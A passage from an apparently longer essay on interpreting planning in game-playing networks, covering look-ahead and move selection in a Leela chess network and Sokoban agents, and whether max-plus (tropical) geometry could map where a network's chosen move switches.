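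A selection circuit should behave this way, but a set of separate rules that each favour a move might too. Cruz also found traces of moves up to the seventh, although the probes were much less accurate that far ahead. The mechanism varied with the type of puzzle. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captured on the square where the player had just moved and the third move went elsewhere. When all three moves ended on the same square, two heads in layer 11 mattered more.

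The network's final move does not always follow the line that look-ahead supports. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied the network's output layer to its intermediate activations to see which move ranked highest at each depth. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move ranked highest at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. The earlier tests for look-ahead gave similar results on these puzzles, though the effects were somewhat smaller.

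The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the puzzles, but the network usually played a quiet move. Later layers increasingly favoured safe positions. Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations in layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change let the network solve 519 that it had previously failed but made it fail 129 that it had previously solved, so the preference for safety is often useful.

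In 63.4% of the 8,648 puzzles, the correct move was still the network's first choice after the last attention step, and the final feed-forward layer then changed the answer. This may be the most interesting result for locating the selection, because a researcher who had found only the look-ahead heads would have mispredicted the network's move in those puzzles.

### What a tropical tool could add

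None of these Sokoban and chess studies uses max-plus algebra, and it would not apply directly to either main network. The Sokoban network multiplies the outputs of smooth gates, and Leela uses softmax attention. Leela also scores each move by multiplying a vector for the starting square by a vector for the destination, which isn't a piecewise linear operation.

Replacing the smooth parts with hard versions would leave far too many cases. On a 10 × 10 board, the Sokoban network computes 115,200 gate values per move. If each were either on or off, there would be up to 2^115,200 patterns. Leela's attention heads make 23,040 choices among 64 squares for each board, which allows about 10^41,600 combinations.

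The competition between directions at a single Sokoban square is much smaller, involving four directions and 13 of the path channels. A piecewise linear approximation could show exactly where the winning direction changes, which would be useful because the trained weights are not symmetric. In the simplified example, suppose the first direction suppresses the second with weight 0.6 and the second suppresses the first with weight 0.4. A route with strength 0.45 in the first direction then beats one with strength 0.5 in the second. The boundary between the two outcomes would directly measure this bias toward the first direction.

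Such an analysis would explain which direction wins for given strengths, but not where the strengths come from. The comparison step in Sokoban looks local enough to isolate, but the evaluation behind it is spread over squares and layers, and depends on routes that the network has extended across the board over many ticks. Taufeeque and colleagues also could not explain how the network chooses which box to push next, or why small, apparently irrelevant changes to a level sometimes change its plan.

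In chess, it is less clear that the network has a single comparison step to isolate. The final feed-forward layer is a natural place to look because it often changes the preferred move, but it could simply be adding the last of many small preferences. The shift towards safety builds up over several layers, and Sandmann and colleagues do not have a precise account of how the network implements it.

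The network best suited to a tropical tool is probably one that Bush and colleagues describe only in an appendix. It also plays Sokoban but has no recurrence or smooth gates. Its 24 blocks contain about 98,000 ReLUs, and the only obstacle inside them is layer normalisation, which you could approximate by holding the scaling factors fixed near a given input. Preliminary probes suggest that this network plans too, since their predictions improve with depth until about layer 10 for box movements and about layer 16 for the player's movements.

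Researchers could take a level with two routes and vary the strength of each along the probes' vectors, which gives a two-dimensional slice of the network's activations. If the network selects between the routes, its move should change along a boundary where their strengths balance. Away from that boundary, small changes to the strength of the route not chosen should have no effect.

Running the network at 10,000 points would give a rough version of this map without any tropical geometry. Humayun and colleagues' exact method for two-dimensional slices could also identify the units that switch at the boundary. Researchers could then disable those units and check whether both routes stay active, as they did in the recurrent network.
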